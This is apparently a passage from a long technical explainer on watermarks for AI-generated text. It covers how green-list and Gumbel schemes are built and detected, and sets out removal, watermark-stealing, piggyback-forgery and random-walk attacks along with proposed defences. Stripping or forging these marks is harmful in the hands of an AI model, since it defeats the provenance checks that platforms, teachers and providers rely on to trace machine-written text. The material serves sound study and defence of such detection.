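# Why text watermarks for AI-generated content struggle to resist both removal and forgery

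## How a text watermark works and how it can fail

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Anyone with the secret key can test a passage for the pattern, but ordinary readers can't see it because it adds no characters or labels. Watermarks are meant to show that a particular model helped write a text, which matters to teachers, platforms fighting propaganda and, more recently, regulators. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, gave an early public account of the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. A group at the University of Maryland published a different design two months later. Commercial products now use watermarks, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act as the company's reason for marking Claude's output.

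Providers could also recognize their own output without a watermark, either by logging every response and searching the log or by training a second model to tell machine prose from human prose. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson objected that a searchable log can leak what other people have been using the model for. The second model would have fewer differences to detect as language models improve, because they learn to predict what a human would write.

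A watermark avoids both problems but has others. Even without an attacker, it can fail when the detector flags text the model didn't write, or when the mark in the model's own text is too faint to detect. Someone can also remove the mark or forge it. Measures that make removal harder tend to make forgery easier, for reasons that depend on how the watermark works.

### Where a mark finds room

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more. At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

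p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

Here l_k is the score of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces the same text every time.

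In Anthropic's example, a model has to continue the sentence "The weather today was cold and". It would almost never write "sugary", whereas either "grey" or "overcast" would fit well, and a random number decides between those two. A watermark is made entirely from random choices like this one. Readers don't care which of the likely words is chosen, so a designer can make the choices follow a pattern.

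The room for a watermark in a passage depends on the passage's entropy, which measures how much choice the model has about the next token. Entropy is usually calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate token. Two equally likely candidates give one bit. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson's example of low entropy was "The ball rolls down the", after which the model is more than 99% confident of "hill". A 99-to-1 split has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, which leaves almost no room for a watermark.

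### The green-list scheme

The Maryland design tilts the draw. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a version with a secret key that repeats four steps for every token:

1. Take the last few tokens of the text, the context window, and feed them together with the key into a pseudorandom function. The output of such a function looks random to anyone without the key, yet the same input always produces the same output.
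2. Use that output as a seed to split the vocabulary into two parts: a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. Add a constant δ to the score of every green token and leave the red scores alone.
4. Convert the scores to probabilities as usual, and draw.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used δ = 2 in many of their experiments. At that value, if two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If a red token holds 99% of the probability and the remaining 1% is all green, the red token still keeps about 93%. The watermark therefore has much more effect when several tokens are plausible than when one is nearly certain. The same paper first describes a stricter rule that bars red tokens altogether, which would stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is red.

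The length of the context window, h, is a compromise between resisting edits and keeping the green lists secret. The tokens in the window determine the green list, so changing one token changes the lists at the next h positions, and a long window makes the watermark fragile. With a very short window, the same few lists recur so often that an outsider with enough output can begin to tabulate them, an attack known as watermark stealing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran their experiments with a window of one token and suggested two or three for the basic scheme with a secret key. Aaronson's prototype at OpenAI scored runs of five tokens, made up of four context tokens and the one that followed.

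Detection requires the key and the text, but neither the model nor the prompt. The detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts the tokens that fall on the list for their own position. Someone who writes without any knowledge of the lists will still hit green about a fraction γ of the time, by luck. If G of the T tokens in a passage are green, the surplus over luck is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

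where the denominator is the standard deviation of the count under pure chance.

In an unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, about 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If 130 are green, the surplus of 30 gives z ≈ 4.2. The probability of reaching that score by chance is about 1.1 in 100,000 under the normal approximation and about 1.3 in 100,000 by an exact binomial calculation. This is the chance of a false positive at this score, in which the detector reports a text as marked although the model did not write it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at z > 4, where the normal approximation gives about 3 in 100,000, or some thirty false positives per million unmarked texts.

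These figures hold only if the token colors in unmarked text are independent, like coin tosses, and in real prose they are not quite independent because phrases repeat. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human biographer who writes the name forty times collects forty green tokens from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase once, or lengthening the context window so that exact repeats become rarer. A smaller problem is that the original rule makes the green list exactly a fraction γ of the vocabulary, so the colors of different tokens depend slightly on one another and the z-test is an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) instead draws each token's color independently, which permits an exact binomial test.

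In the experiments, the scheme worked about as the formula predicts. The Maryland group had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue some 500 snippets of news-like web text for about 200 tokens each. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the continuations at the threshold of 4. With δ = 1, it missed 23%. The reported false-positive rate was zero in every setting, but 500 or so human texts per setting are far too few to check a rate of 3 in 100,000. That figure depends on the mathematics and the handling of repeats.

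### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

Adding δ to the green tokens has a price, since the marked model no longer writes quite what the unmarked one would have written. Aaronson's scheme of 2022 avoids the price by leaving the model's probabilities untouched and replacing only the random number that settles each draw. For every candidate token i, the key and the preceding tokens yield a pseudorandom number r_i between 0 and 1. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the software picks the token with the largest value of

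r_i^(1/p_i)

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the key produces the number 0.5 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The first token scores 0.5^1.25, or 0.42, and the second scores 0.95^5, or 0.77, so the less likely token wins. If its number had been 0.7, it would have scored only 0.17 and lost, because an unlikely token needs a number very close to 1 to win.

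This rule chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. When r_i is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln r_i behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens on average once per unit of time. Dividing by p_i gives the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is the one with the shortest wait. When waits of this kind are independent, the probability that a given one is shortest equals its share of the total rate. The rates p_i add up to 1, so token i is chosen with probability p_i. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, writes the same rule as choosing the token with the largest sum of ln p_i and a random term, −ln(−ln r_i). The random term follows the Gumbel distribution, which gives the scheme its usual name.

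To someone without the key, any single response looks like ordinary sampling. But under a fixed key, the same context always produces the same pseudorandom numbers, so a prompt that leads to the same opening tokens will get the same continuation. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson suggested mixing some true randomness back in and accepting a weaker watermark.

The detector looks up the number r that belonged to each token actually present in the text, and adds up

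Σ ln(1/(1 − r))

In unmarked text the r values are uniform and each term averages 1, so 200 tokens score around 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In marked text, the selection favors tokens with large r values. If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, the chosen token always has the larger r, and the average term rises to 1.5. The total is then about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. But if the model is certain of each next token, it picks that token regardless of r, so the r values stay uniform and the score looks the same as for unmarked text.

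Between those extremes, text with less entropy must be longer for the watermark to be detected. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to keep the error rate below α grows in proportion to log(1/α) divided by the square of the average entropy per token. Reducing the error rate therefore takes little extra text, but halving the entropy quadruples the length needed. Part of this requirement comes from the scoring formula, although no formula helps at zero entropy. Lattimore, at Google DeepMind, replaced the logarithm in the formula with a truncated power law. When every step has one dominant token and one alternative of small probability β, the length that Lattimore's test needs grows roughly as 1/β, while Aaronson's guarantee requires something nearer 1/β². Lattimore's analysis treats the pseudorandom numbers as truly random, which Lattimore concedes is not strictly correct.

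Aaronson reported in the 2022 lecture that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for the OpenAI prototype to give a reasonable signal. OpenAI never shipped it. The company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike the idea and go to a competitor, as Aaronson recalled in *Theory and AI Alignment* in late 2025. SynthID-Text, the Google system that marks Gemini's output and that Anthropic adapted for Claude, uses a closely related method.

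### Text that carries little signal

Length matters as much in the green-list scheme. With γ = 0.5, even a passage in which every single token is green scores only √T, so a text of fewer than 16 tokens cannot reach z = 4 at all. More realistic shares of green tokens need more room:

| Share of green tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | z = 0.7 | z = 1.4 | z = 3.2 |
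| 65% | z = 2.1 | z = 4.2 | z = 9.5 |
| 80% | z = 4.2 | z = 8.5 | z = 19.0 |

The bottom row roughly matches what Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured on open-ended news prose. Low-entropy text falls near the top, where a thousand tokens may not be enough.

Factual and exact writing is usually where a watermark has too few word choices to work with. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and that a model doing the sum can only follow "2 + 2 =" with "4". Code has many such places, though comments and other arbitrary wording leave some choice. When Claude proofreads a human draft, nearly all the words in the result are the human's, so only the few corrections can carry the watermark. Aaronson's favorite example is a list of prime numbers, where perhaps only the spacing is free.

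In the Maryland experiments, two ordinary news continuations that the paper prints scored around 12. A hockey report that opened with a string of timestamps scored 2.4. A sports story that the model had evidently memorized and reproduced almost word for word scored −1.1, which means it had slightly fewer green words than expected by chance. No method of marking word choices could distinguish that output from the journalist's original, because the two texts were nearly the same.

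A low score is therefore poor evidence that a human wrote the passage. It may be short or formulaic, or it may come from another model that uses a different key or no watermark.

### Removal, forgery and what an attacker holds

The error rates computed above cover only misses and false positives that happen by chance, so they do not measure how well the mark resists an attacker who causes these errors deliberately. An attacker can cause a miss through removal, which many papers call scrubbing, by changing marked text so that the detector no longer finds the mark. Forgery, or spoofing, means making text the model did not write pass as marked, which is a false positive.

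Removal and forgery appeal to different people. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a student or journalist who has a model write an article and then removes the mark to claim originality, and a company that resells a competitor's model as its own and needs to remove the competitor's mark. Aaronson's lecture gives another example, a propagandist who floods blogs with seemingly independent comments. The student harms whoever relied on the work being human, and the reseller harms the firm whose model it was. Aaronson thought that most misuses of a text model require hiding its involvement. If he is right, removal matters more than forgery for ordinary abuse.

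A forger, by contrast, wants a text to be attributed to a model. Pang and colleagues describe fake news posted with a company's mark so that its model seems to be the source, and malicious code slipped into public software, for which the company may be held responsible. These attacks mainly harm the provider, but where a school or employer treats the mark as proof that someone used AI, a forged mark could as easily incriminate a person. A forger can also edit a genuinely marked passage, reversing its meaning with a few changes that leave most of the marked tokens in place. This is piggyback forgery, which Pang and colleagues call "piggyback spoofing."

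What an attacker can accomplish depends on what is at hand, and the published attacks differ widely in what they assume.

Marked text is the easiest material for an attacker to get, since any customer of the model can ask for it. Pang and colleagues' piggyback forgery needs only one response, whereas the stealing attacks they compare it with assume a million queries or millions of marked tokens. Some interfaces also return the model's likeliest candidates at each position with their probabilities, which are more useful to an attacker than the text alone. Text alone can reveal little. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine from responses alone whether a Claude model was watermarked, as Anthropic said it was. A published test found no watermark in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a suggestive shift, but the result was inconclusive under rules fixed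 in advance. Even a test for the mark's presence works only where the model's choice of words is uncertain, and an attacker who fails to detect a mark has not shown that there is none.

An attacker may also have access to the detector's answers. Some detectors return only a yes or no, while others return a score, which shows whether a small change moved the text closer to the threshold or further from it. Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the score and make a number of queries that grows only in proportion to the text's length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recognised the danger early and advised providers to watch for users who submit many slight variants of one passage. OpenAI was wary of offering a public web page for checking text because an attacker might use it too, according to Aaronson in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). Anthropic restricts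 who may use its detector, though it plans to widen access.

Anyone who holds the key can compute every green list or every r without guesses or queries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much this helps an attacker remove a watermark. In their example, the attacker changes 200 of 1,000 tokens, all of them initially green under the strict rule with a window of one. An attacker who knows the lists can turn two tokens red with each change, the altered one and its neighbor, which leaves 600 green and a score of about 6.3. Without that knowledge, each change turns only one token red on average, which leaves 800 green and a score of about 19. The watermark survives in both cases, but the informed attacker turns twice as many tokens red with the same number of edits.

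The key is far more useful for forgery, because its holder can apply the marking rule to any model's output. In the AXRP interview, Aaronson considered publishing the key, which would let anyone check a text without going through OpenAI's servers. But it would also let anyone keep revising a text until the mark disappeared. The host, Daniel Filan, added that a rival company could build a chatbot that produces horrible text and mark that text as OpenAI's. Aaronson answered that the key should stay secret if a watermark is to protect against that.

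## Why resisting removal and resisting forgery conflict

A watermark must survive small edits to resist removal, because people correct, trim and reword what a model writes. But a detector that still finds the mark after small edits will also find it after a small edit that reverses what the text says, so a forger can make such an edit without the key. The length of the context window causes a separate conflict between surviving edits and keeping the marking rule secret.

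### A reversal can be one word long

Suppose a city official asks a marked model to summarize an engineering report, and the answer contains this passage:

Engineers inspected the Mill Street bridge in March. They found no cracks in the main supports and advised the city to keep the bridge open to trucks.

Someone changes "no" to "deep" and posts the result. The model now appears to have endorsed sending trucks over a cracked bridge.

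The edit barely affects the watermark. Suppose the whole answer has 200 tokens, 150 of them green, and each green list holds half the vocabulary. The score is then z ≈ 7.1, compared with the usual threshold of 4. If the context window is one token long and each word is a single token, the edit can change the color of the replaced token and the one after it. Even if both turn from green to red, 148 green tokens remain and z is still about 6.8. With a window of four, the edit can affect five tokens, and z falls to about 6.4 at worst.

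Changing "inspected" to "examined" lowers the detection score in the same way as an edit that matters to the reader, because the detector only counts green tokens. If the threshold is low enough for text to still pass as watermarked after the harmless edit, the text will also pass after a harmful one.

Pang and colleagues define this tolerance formally. A mark is (ε, δ)-robust if each text within ε edits of any detected marked text has a probability below δ of escaping detection. These texts include ones whose meaning the edits have reversed. Raising ε therefore makes the mark harder to remove but also gives a forger more altered texts to pass off as the model's. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) describes the same contradiction in most current techniques and concludes that a detector should determine whether someone has modified the text.

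### Piggyback forgery in experiments

Pang and colleagues measured how much a forger can change in practice. They tested three marks:

- the green-list scheme with a window of one token;
- Unigram, which uses a single fixed green list for every position;
- Exp, which applies Aaronson's selection rule with a repeating list of 256 keys.

Two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, answered 500 prompts. The answers were at most 200 tokens long for the two green-list watermarks and 70 for Exp, whose detector is slow. The detection threshold was z = 4 for the green-list watermarks and a p-value of 0.05 for Exp. The Exp threshold is lenient, since it would flag about one in twenty unwatermarked texts as watermarked by chance.

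In the first experiment, the group inserted toxic words at random positions and recorded how many could be added to each text before the detector no longer found the watermark. The median was above 20% of the original length for all three watermarks, or more than 40 inserted tokens in a 200-token answer. On OpenAI's moderation model, which scores text for violations of the company's usage policy, the original answers averaged about 0.01 and the altered ones had a median above 0.8.

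For Unigram, a short calculation shows where this room comes from. Inserted tokens have nothing to do with the key, so they turn out green at the chance rate and leave the surplus of green tokens unchanged on average. They only make the text longer, which raises the standard deviation in the denominator of z. If a text of l tokens scores z and the forger inserts s more, the expected score becomes

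z′ = z √(l / (l + s))

This stays at or above the threshold T as long as

s / l ≤ (z² − T²) / T²

An attacker could thus add 250 foreign tokens to a 200-token answer that scores 6 before its expected score fell to 4, or 600 if the answer scored 8. Because these limits are based on averages, a text padded to the limit would score below 4 about half the time. When Pang and colleagues compared the formula with their Unigram texts, about 86% of the measured maximums were within the formula's limit. In a scheme with a context window, each insertion also disturbs the tokens after it, so fewer can be added.

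Adding random toxic words shows how much editing the marks can survive, but the resulting text would fool few readers. The second experiment came closer to a real forgery. GPT-4 changed fewer than three words in each answer to make it false or reverse its meaning. With the green-list mark on Llama-2-7B, 94.17% of the edited answers still scored above 4. The group also read 100 edited answers and judged 92 of them to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. If that sample is representative, at least 86% of the edited answers both scored above 4 and met that description.

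The score moved little in individual cases. For a profile of the sprinter Usain Bolt, it fell from 6.15 to 5.58 when his eight Olympic gold medals were changed to three. A biography of Alan Turing still scored 5.98 after edits that changed his birth year to 1950 and made him American. The other watermarks and the second model gave similar results. Lengthening the window to four tokens reduced the number of toxic words a text could contain and still pass as watermarked, but the short, fluent edits worked about as well as before.

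Piggyback forgery requires neither the key nor access to the detector, so it would work against a provider that kept both secret. Its success depends much more on the detector's tolerance than on which model wrote the text. But the forger has to start from a real answer and keep most of it. *DualGuard* (2025) therefore separates piggyback forgery from attacks that learn the marking rule. Someone who has learned the rule can mark an entire text of their own, and the length of the context window affects how hard the rule is to learn.

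### The length of the context window

In the green-list scheme, a token's color depends on the token itself and on the h tokens before it. The color carries over from the original text only if all h + 1 of them are unchanged. If an editor replaces a share p of the tokens at random, this happens with probability

(1 − p)^(h+1)

If the editor has changed any of the h + 1 tokens that determine a position's color, the position is in effect green at the chance rate, so on average it adds nothing to the surplus of green tokens. The length of the text stays the same, so z shrinks in proportion to the share of positions where all h + 1 tokens are unchanged.

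If someone replaces one token in five in a text that scores 8, the surviving share with a window of one is 0.8², or 64%, and the score falls to about 5.1. With a window of four, the share is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the score falls to about 2.6, well below the threshold. The table also shows two other windows and the number of different contexts that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows.

| Context window | Share of positions that survive | z after the edits | Possible contexts |
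|---|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed list) | 80% | 6.4 | 1 |
| 1 token | 64% | 5.1 | 50,000 |
| 2 tokens | 51% | 4.1 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 tokens | 33% | 2.6 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ |

To lower the score from 8 to 4, an editor must replace about 29% of the tokens at random if the window is one token long, but only about 13% if the window is four tokens long.

The calculation assumes that the edits are scattered. Rewriting a single block of 40 tokens in a 200-token text also replaces a fifth of it, but disturbs only the block and the few tokens after it. Even with a window of four, 156 positions survive and the score stays near 6.2. The formula also assumes that the editor doesn't know the lists.

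The last column of the table shows why a short window makes forgery easier. To write marked text, a forger has to learn which tokens are green in which contexts. With one fixed list, the forger has only one rule to learn. With a window of one, a million tokens of marked output contain each context 20 times on average, and a context such as "the" thousands of times, which is enough to see which next tokens the model favors more than it would without the watermark. With a window of four, the same million tokens can include at most a million of the 6.25 × 10¹⁸ possible contexts, and most of those appear only once.

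The detector's tolerance also helps this forger. With half the vocabulary green, a 200-token text passes at z = 4 if about 65% of its tokens are green, so the forger can guess in unfamiliar contexts and rely on knowledge of the common ones. A long window protects the rule only if different windows usually produce different seeds. If the seed were the sum of the four tokens' ID numbers, there would be fewer than 200,000 possible sums, and contexts with the same sum would share a green list. Pang and colleagues mention a stealing attack that succeeded against a four-token window.

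Designers have generally accepted the risk of theft in exchange for resistance to edits. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* that existing schemes use a window of one to three tokens. Unigram goes furthest in this direction. Pang and colleagues describe it as twice as robust as the ordinary green-list scheme, which is consistent with each replacement affecting one token under Unigram and two under the ordinary scheme. They also consider Unigram more likely to leak its pattern.

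The trade-off arises because, with the usual way of computing the seed, changing any token in the window changes the whole list. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) introduces a scheme called SEEK that changes this step. Several tokens in the window can each support detection independently, so the mark can survive a change to one of them even when the window is long. Across three sets of tests, the paper reports gains over earlier methods of 82% to 92% in resistance to forgeries that depend on learning the rule from statistics, and of 6% to 25% in resistance to removal. SEEK doesn't address piggyback forgeries like the altered bridge report, and a mark that survives more edits leaves at least as much room for them.

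### Deciding which texts count as forgeries

Whether robustness and unforgeability can coexist depends on what counts as a forgery. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) define both properties against the same attacker, who has realistic computing power, can collect responses from the marked model and can submit texts to the detector. In a version for public checking, the attacker also holds the detection key. The definitions rely on a closeness test, Φ, which returns 1 if a candidate text ζ roughly copies some part of a model response y, and 0 otherwise.

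- **Robustness:** the attacker cannot produce a text that is close to a response they have seen and that the detector nevertheless rejects.
- **Unforgeability:** the attacker cannot produce a text that the detector accepts although it is far from every response they have seen.

"Cannot" here means that the chance of success is negligible and shrinks rapidly as the keys get longer. Taken together, the definitions say that

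the detector accepts ζ ⟺ Φ(ζ, y) = 1 for some response y the attacker has seen

Robustness supplies the implication from right to left, and unforgeability the one from left to right.

Unforgeability is a stronger requirement than a low false-positive rate, which Lin and colleagues call soundness. Soundness covers text written without any information about the key. A forger has some of that information, because every watermarked response and every answer from the detector depends on the key.

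An older, stricter standard of unforgeability comes from digital signatures, where changing a single character of a signed document invalidates the signature. Under that standard, any accepted text that the model did not output word for word is a forgery. If someone changes "inspected" to "examined" in the bridge report, robustness requires the detector to accept the new version because it is one word from a genuine response, but strict unforgeability requires the detector to reject it because the model never wrote it. No algorithm can do both, whatever cryptography it uses. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) likewise describes earlier forms of unforgeability as incompatible with the robustness that a useful watermark needs.

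The contradiction disappears once both definitions use the same Φ. The version with "examined" is close to a real response, so it no longer counts as a forgery, and the detector can accept it without violating either definition. More generally, the two properties are compatible if the detector is allowed to accept every text it must accept. Lin and colleagues prove that such a mark can exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, for models with enough entropy. Their construction hides a signature in each block of text, and the signature tolerates small changes to the block before it.

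The drawback is that everything within the allowed distance now counts as the model's work. The report of "deep cracks" is exactly as close to the original as the version with "examined", so the detector accepts it and the definition doesn't count it as a forgery. Unforgeability in this sense protects a provider against someone who attaches its mark to an unrelated text, but not against piggyback forgery with small edits.

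The choice of distance also matters. Lin and colleagues' concrete scheme uses the Hamming distance, which compares two strings of equal length position by position and counts the differences. Reversing the meaning by replacing "no" with "deep" changes few positions if each word is one token. Inserting a harmless "also" near the start of a block shifts everything after it, so most later positions in the block may differ. By this measure, the reversal can be closer to the original than the harmless insertion is. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Hamming distance may miss many kinds of removal attack. They expect that similar signatures can be built for a looser form of edit distance, which would handle insertions better, but the reversal would still be only one word away from the original.

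For longer texts, the detector accepts the whole text if any sufficiently long stretch of it is close to a real response, so that it can catch a student who copies two pages of a ten-page essay. This also lets a forger surround a genuine passage with any other text. Acceptance therefore means that the text contains a near-copy of something the model wrote, not that the model wrote the whole text. The guarantee also has a small gap, because when a stretch of several blocks passes the test, the proof shows only that the blocks before the last one are close to real output.

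Lin and colleagues doubt that any single closeness test could settle every question of attribution, so they add a property called recoverability. When the detector accepts a text, it also returns most of the original passage the text came from. A reader can then judge whether an edit changed the meaning, so the closeness test doesn't need to measure that. For example, a reader who checked the altered bridge report would see that the model had written "no cracks", unless the altered sentence was in the part the scheme cannot recover.

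### Marks that depend on meaning

Another reply is that closeness should be measured by meaning rather than by counting words. A mark should survive a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, even if most of the words change, and break when a one-word change reverses the meaning. If a designer could build such a mark, the detector could accept "examined" and reject "deep".

An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, tried to train one. An and colleagues first released the work in 2025 and published it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. In their system the green list depends on what the whole text means. The system works in three steps:

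1. A small neural network, the mapping model, reads a finished draft and assigns every token in the vocabulary to the green or the red list.
2. A language model paraphrases the draft, with a boost to the scores of the green tokens.
3. To check a text later, the detector runs the mapping model on that text, obtains a list and measures how green the text is by that list.

The mapping model should produce nearly the same list for a paraphrase of the marked text, so the words should still be mostly green. Reversing the text's meaning should change the list and eliminate the surplus of green words. The method needs a complete text before it can choose a list, so it marks drafts by rewriting them.

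An and colleagues trained the mapping model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and adjusts itself toward those that earn a higher reward. For each training text, the system made a marked version and then three altered copies of it: a paraphrase, a copy with its sentiment reversed and a copy with hate speech inserted. Writing D for the detection score, the reward was

R = D(marked) + D(paraphrased) − D(sentiment reversed) − D(hate speech inserted) − penalties

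The penalties on unmarked text solve two problems. First, detection is easiest when unmarked texts score very low, but forged texts then have no room to score lower. An and colleagues therefore penalized any departure of the unmarked score from a midpoint of 0.5. Second, the mapping model could earn its reward by giving a low score to anything that contained hate speech, marked or not, which would make it a hate-speech detector instead of a watermark. To prevent this, they altered the unmarked texts in the same three ways and penalized departures from 0.5 in the altered versions too.

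An and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability, in percent, that a text from the group being tested scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked text. 100 means perfect separation and 50 means chance. The figures below are for 200 news-like web texts, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the language model and the methods tuned to similar text quality. The third row is their own earlier method, which trained the mapping model to tell the two kinds of edit apart but did not optimize detection directly.

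| Method | Marked (high is good) | Paraphrased (high is good) | Sentiment reversed (low is good) | Hate speech inserted (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, window of one | 100.0 | 72.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| One fixed green list | 99.5 | 82.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Earlier meaning-based method | 98.0 | 72.0 | 34.7 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 97.3 | 95.1 | 31.8 | 1.3 |

The ordinary green lists failed against both kinds of forgery, much as Pang and colleagues' experiments would suggest. The trained mark survived paraphrasing better than either green list and broke almost completely when hate speech was inserted, though it was slightly harder to detect in unaltered text. Results were similar with a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mark also survived attacks not used in training, with an AUC of 99.2 after paraphrasing by a different model and 94.4 after translation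 into Chinese and back.

These figures show that a mark can respond to some changes of meaning, but they are weaker evidence than they look. An AUC doesn't measure how many forgeries would pass at a threshold strict enough to protect innocent writers. A value of 31.8 for reversed sentiment means a forged text still outscores an unmarked one about a third of the time. And in three of the four combinations of language model and dataset, paraphrased texts were easier to detect than the marked texts they came from. Paraphrasing normally weakens a mark, so the mapping model may still be reacting partly to traces of the paraphrasing itself. An and colleagues found that this tendency was strong when they removed the penalties on altered unmarked text.

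The training also covered only two kinds of harmful edit, both fairly conspicuous. The hate-speech attack added two to five short sentences, and the sentiment attack aimed for a clear shift in tone. Changing Bolt's eight medals to three alters a fact but not the tone. An and colleagues point out that ordinary sentence-embedding models, which turn the meaning of a text into numbers, often miss a large change in meaning when the change in wording is small. Their results don't show whether training on tone and hate speech also helps a model detect changes to dates, quantities and names.

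A deeper difficulty with letting the mark break is that the same break can both prevent forgery and count as removal. Suppose a propagandist has a model write a long article, then adds a few hateful sentences that break the mark. This protects the provider's reputation, but a platform looking for machine-written propaganda can no longer use the mark to find the article, even though the model wrote nearly all of it. *DualGuard* makes a related criticism of the group's earlier method, that excluding malicious text from attribution neither identifies it as malicious nor helps trace its source.

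### What a single yes or no cannot settle

Only one part of the conflict is logically unavoidable. A detector that answers yes or no cannot accept every lightly edited text and also reject every edited text. If it measures closeness by the number of changed words, it can't even reject every edit that reverses the meaning, because some of those edits change a single word. Secret keys and stronger cryptography don't change this. The length of the window, the measure of closeness and the number of different answers the detector can give are design choices.

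The most direct way around the logical part of the conflict is to have the detector give more than one answer. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, separates detection from attribution. Detection tolerates edits and can be used, for instance, to find misinformation spread by a model's users. Attribution requires an exact match with the model's output and is used to hold the model's owner responsible. An altered text can then pass the detection test and fail the attribution test without contradiction. Christ and Gunn had already built a scheme with a separate, unforgeable attribution test in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). Pang and colleagues similarly recommend combining a robust watermark with a signature, since the watermark alone cannot prove that a text is authentic and the signature alone is easy to remove.

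Feng and colleagues put two marks into every token of the same text, using a separate key for each. The robust mark depends on only one preceding token. The fragile mark's seed depends on all the text so far, so changing a word scrambles that mark at every later position. If the detector finds both marks, it reports the text as intact. If it finds only the robust mark, it reports tampering, and if it doesn't find the robust mark, it reports no watermark.

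The group tested this scheme, called Cocktail, on two small open models with 500 texts for each combination of model and dataset. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of intact texts, it caught between 89.5% and 100% of the altered ones. Feng and colleagues also tried detecting alterations with four single marks, treating an unusually low score as a sign of tampering. None caught more than 23.1%, and SynthID's method, on which Cocktail builds, caught at most 13%. Cocktail's fragile window had to be long. The scheme caught 7% of the altered texts with a window of 40 characters and 88% with one of 200, which helps explain why Pang and colleagues' window of four tokens did so little against short edits.

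The second mark uses some of the entropy that the first could have used. Cocktail still attributed 79% to 92% of paraphrased texts to the model, depending on the setting and on how the designers divided the strength between the marks. SynthID's method attributed 85% to 91%.

Feng and colleagues' attacks also changed more of the text than a typical piggyback forgery does. They replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random, or reversed the sentiment by changing at most 5% to 30% of the words. Changing a single word near the start of a text would scramble most of the fragile mark, but changing one in the last sentence would leave most of it in place, and the detector might report the text as intact. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the final segments separately but have not yet tried it. The scheme ignores differences in spacing, capital letters and lookalike characters, but any real change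 of wording can count as tampering, whether it corrects a misspelled name or turns "no cracks" into "deep cracks".

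## Proofs about removal and the assumptions they need

A watermark that survives a set number of edits can still fail when an attacker makes more. Two proofs apply to every text watermark. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that removes any watermark if the attacker has two particular tools. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector can separate a model's text from human text. Both proofs are valid, so the dispute is about whether real models and attackers meet their assumptions.

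### A random walk among good answers

Zhang and colleagues start from the attacker's goal. A student with a watermarked essay doesn't need a paraphrase of it, only some unmarked essay that would get the same grade. They call a mark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a serious loss of quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. Lin and colleagues prove robustness only for texts close to a real response, so their mark is weak in this sense and the theorem does not rule it out.

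The attacker's two tools are "oracles", which means that the proof takes their answers for granted:

- The **quality oracle** judges whether an answer is still good. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1.
- The **perturbation oracle** is a source of small changes. It takes the same input and returns a randomly altered answer, which is at least as good as the one before with probability ε_pert or more. This probability can be low, but it cannot be zero.

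The attacker doesn't have the key and knows nothing about the marking scheme. After the judge scores the marked answer, the attacker asks for random changes one at a time, keeping each new version only if it scores at least as high as the original.

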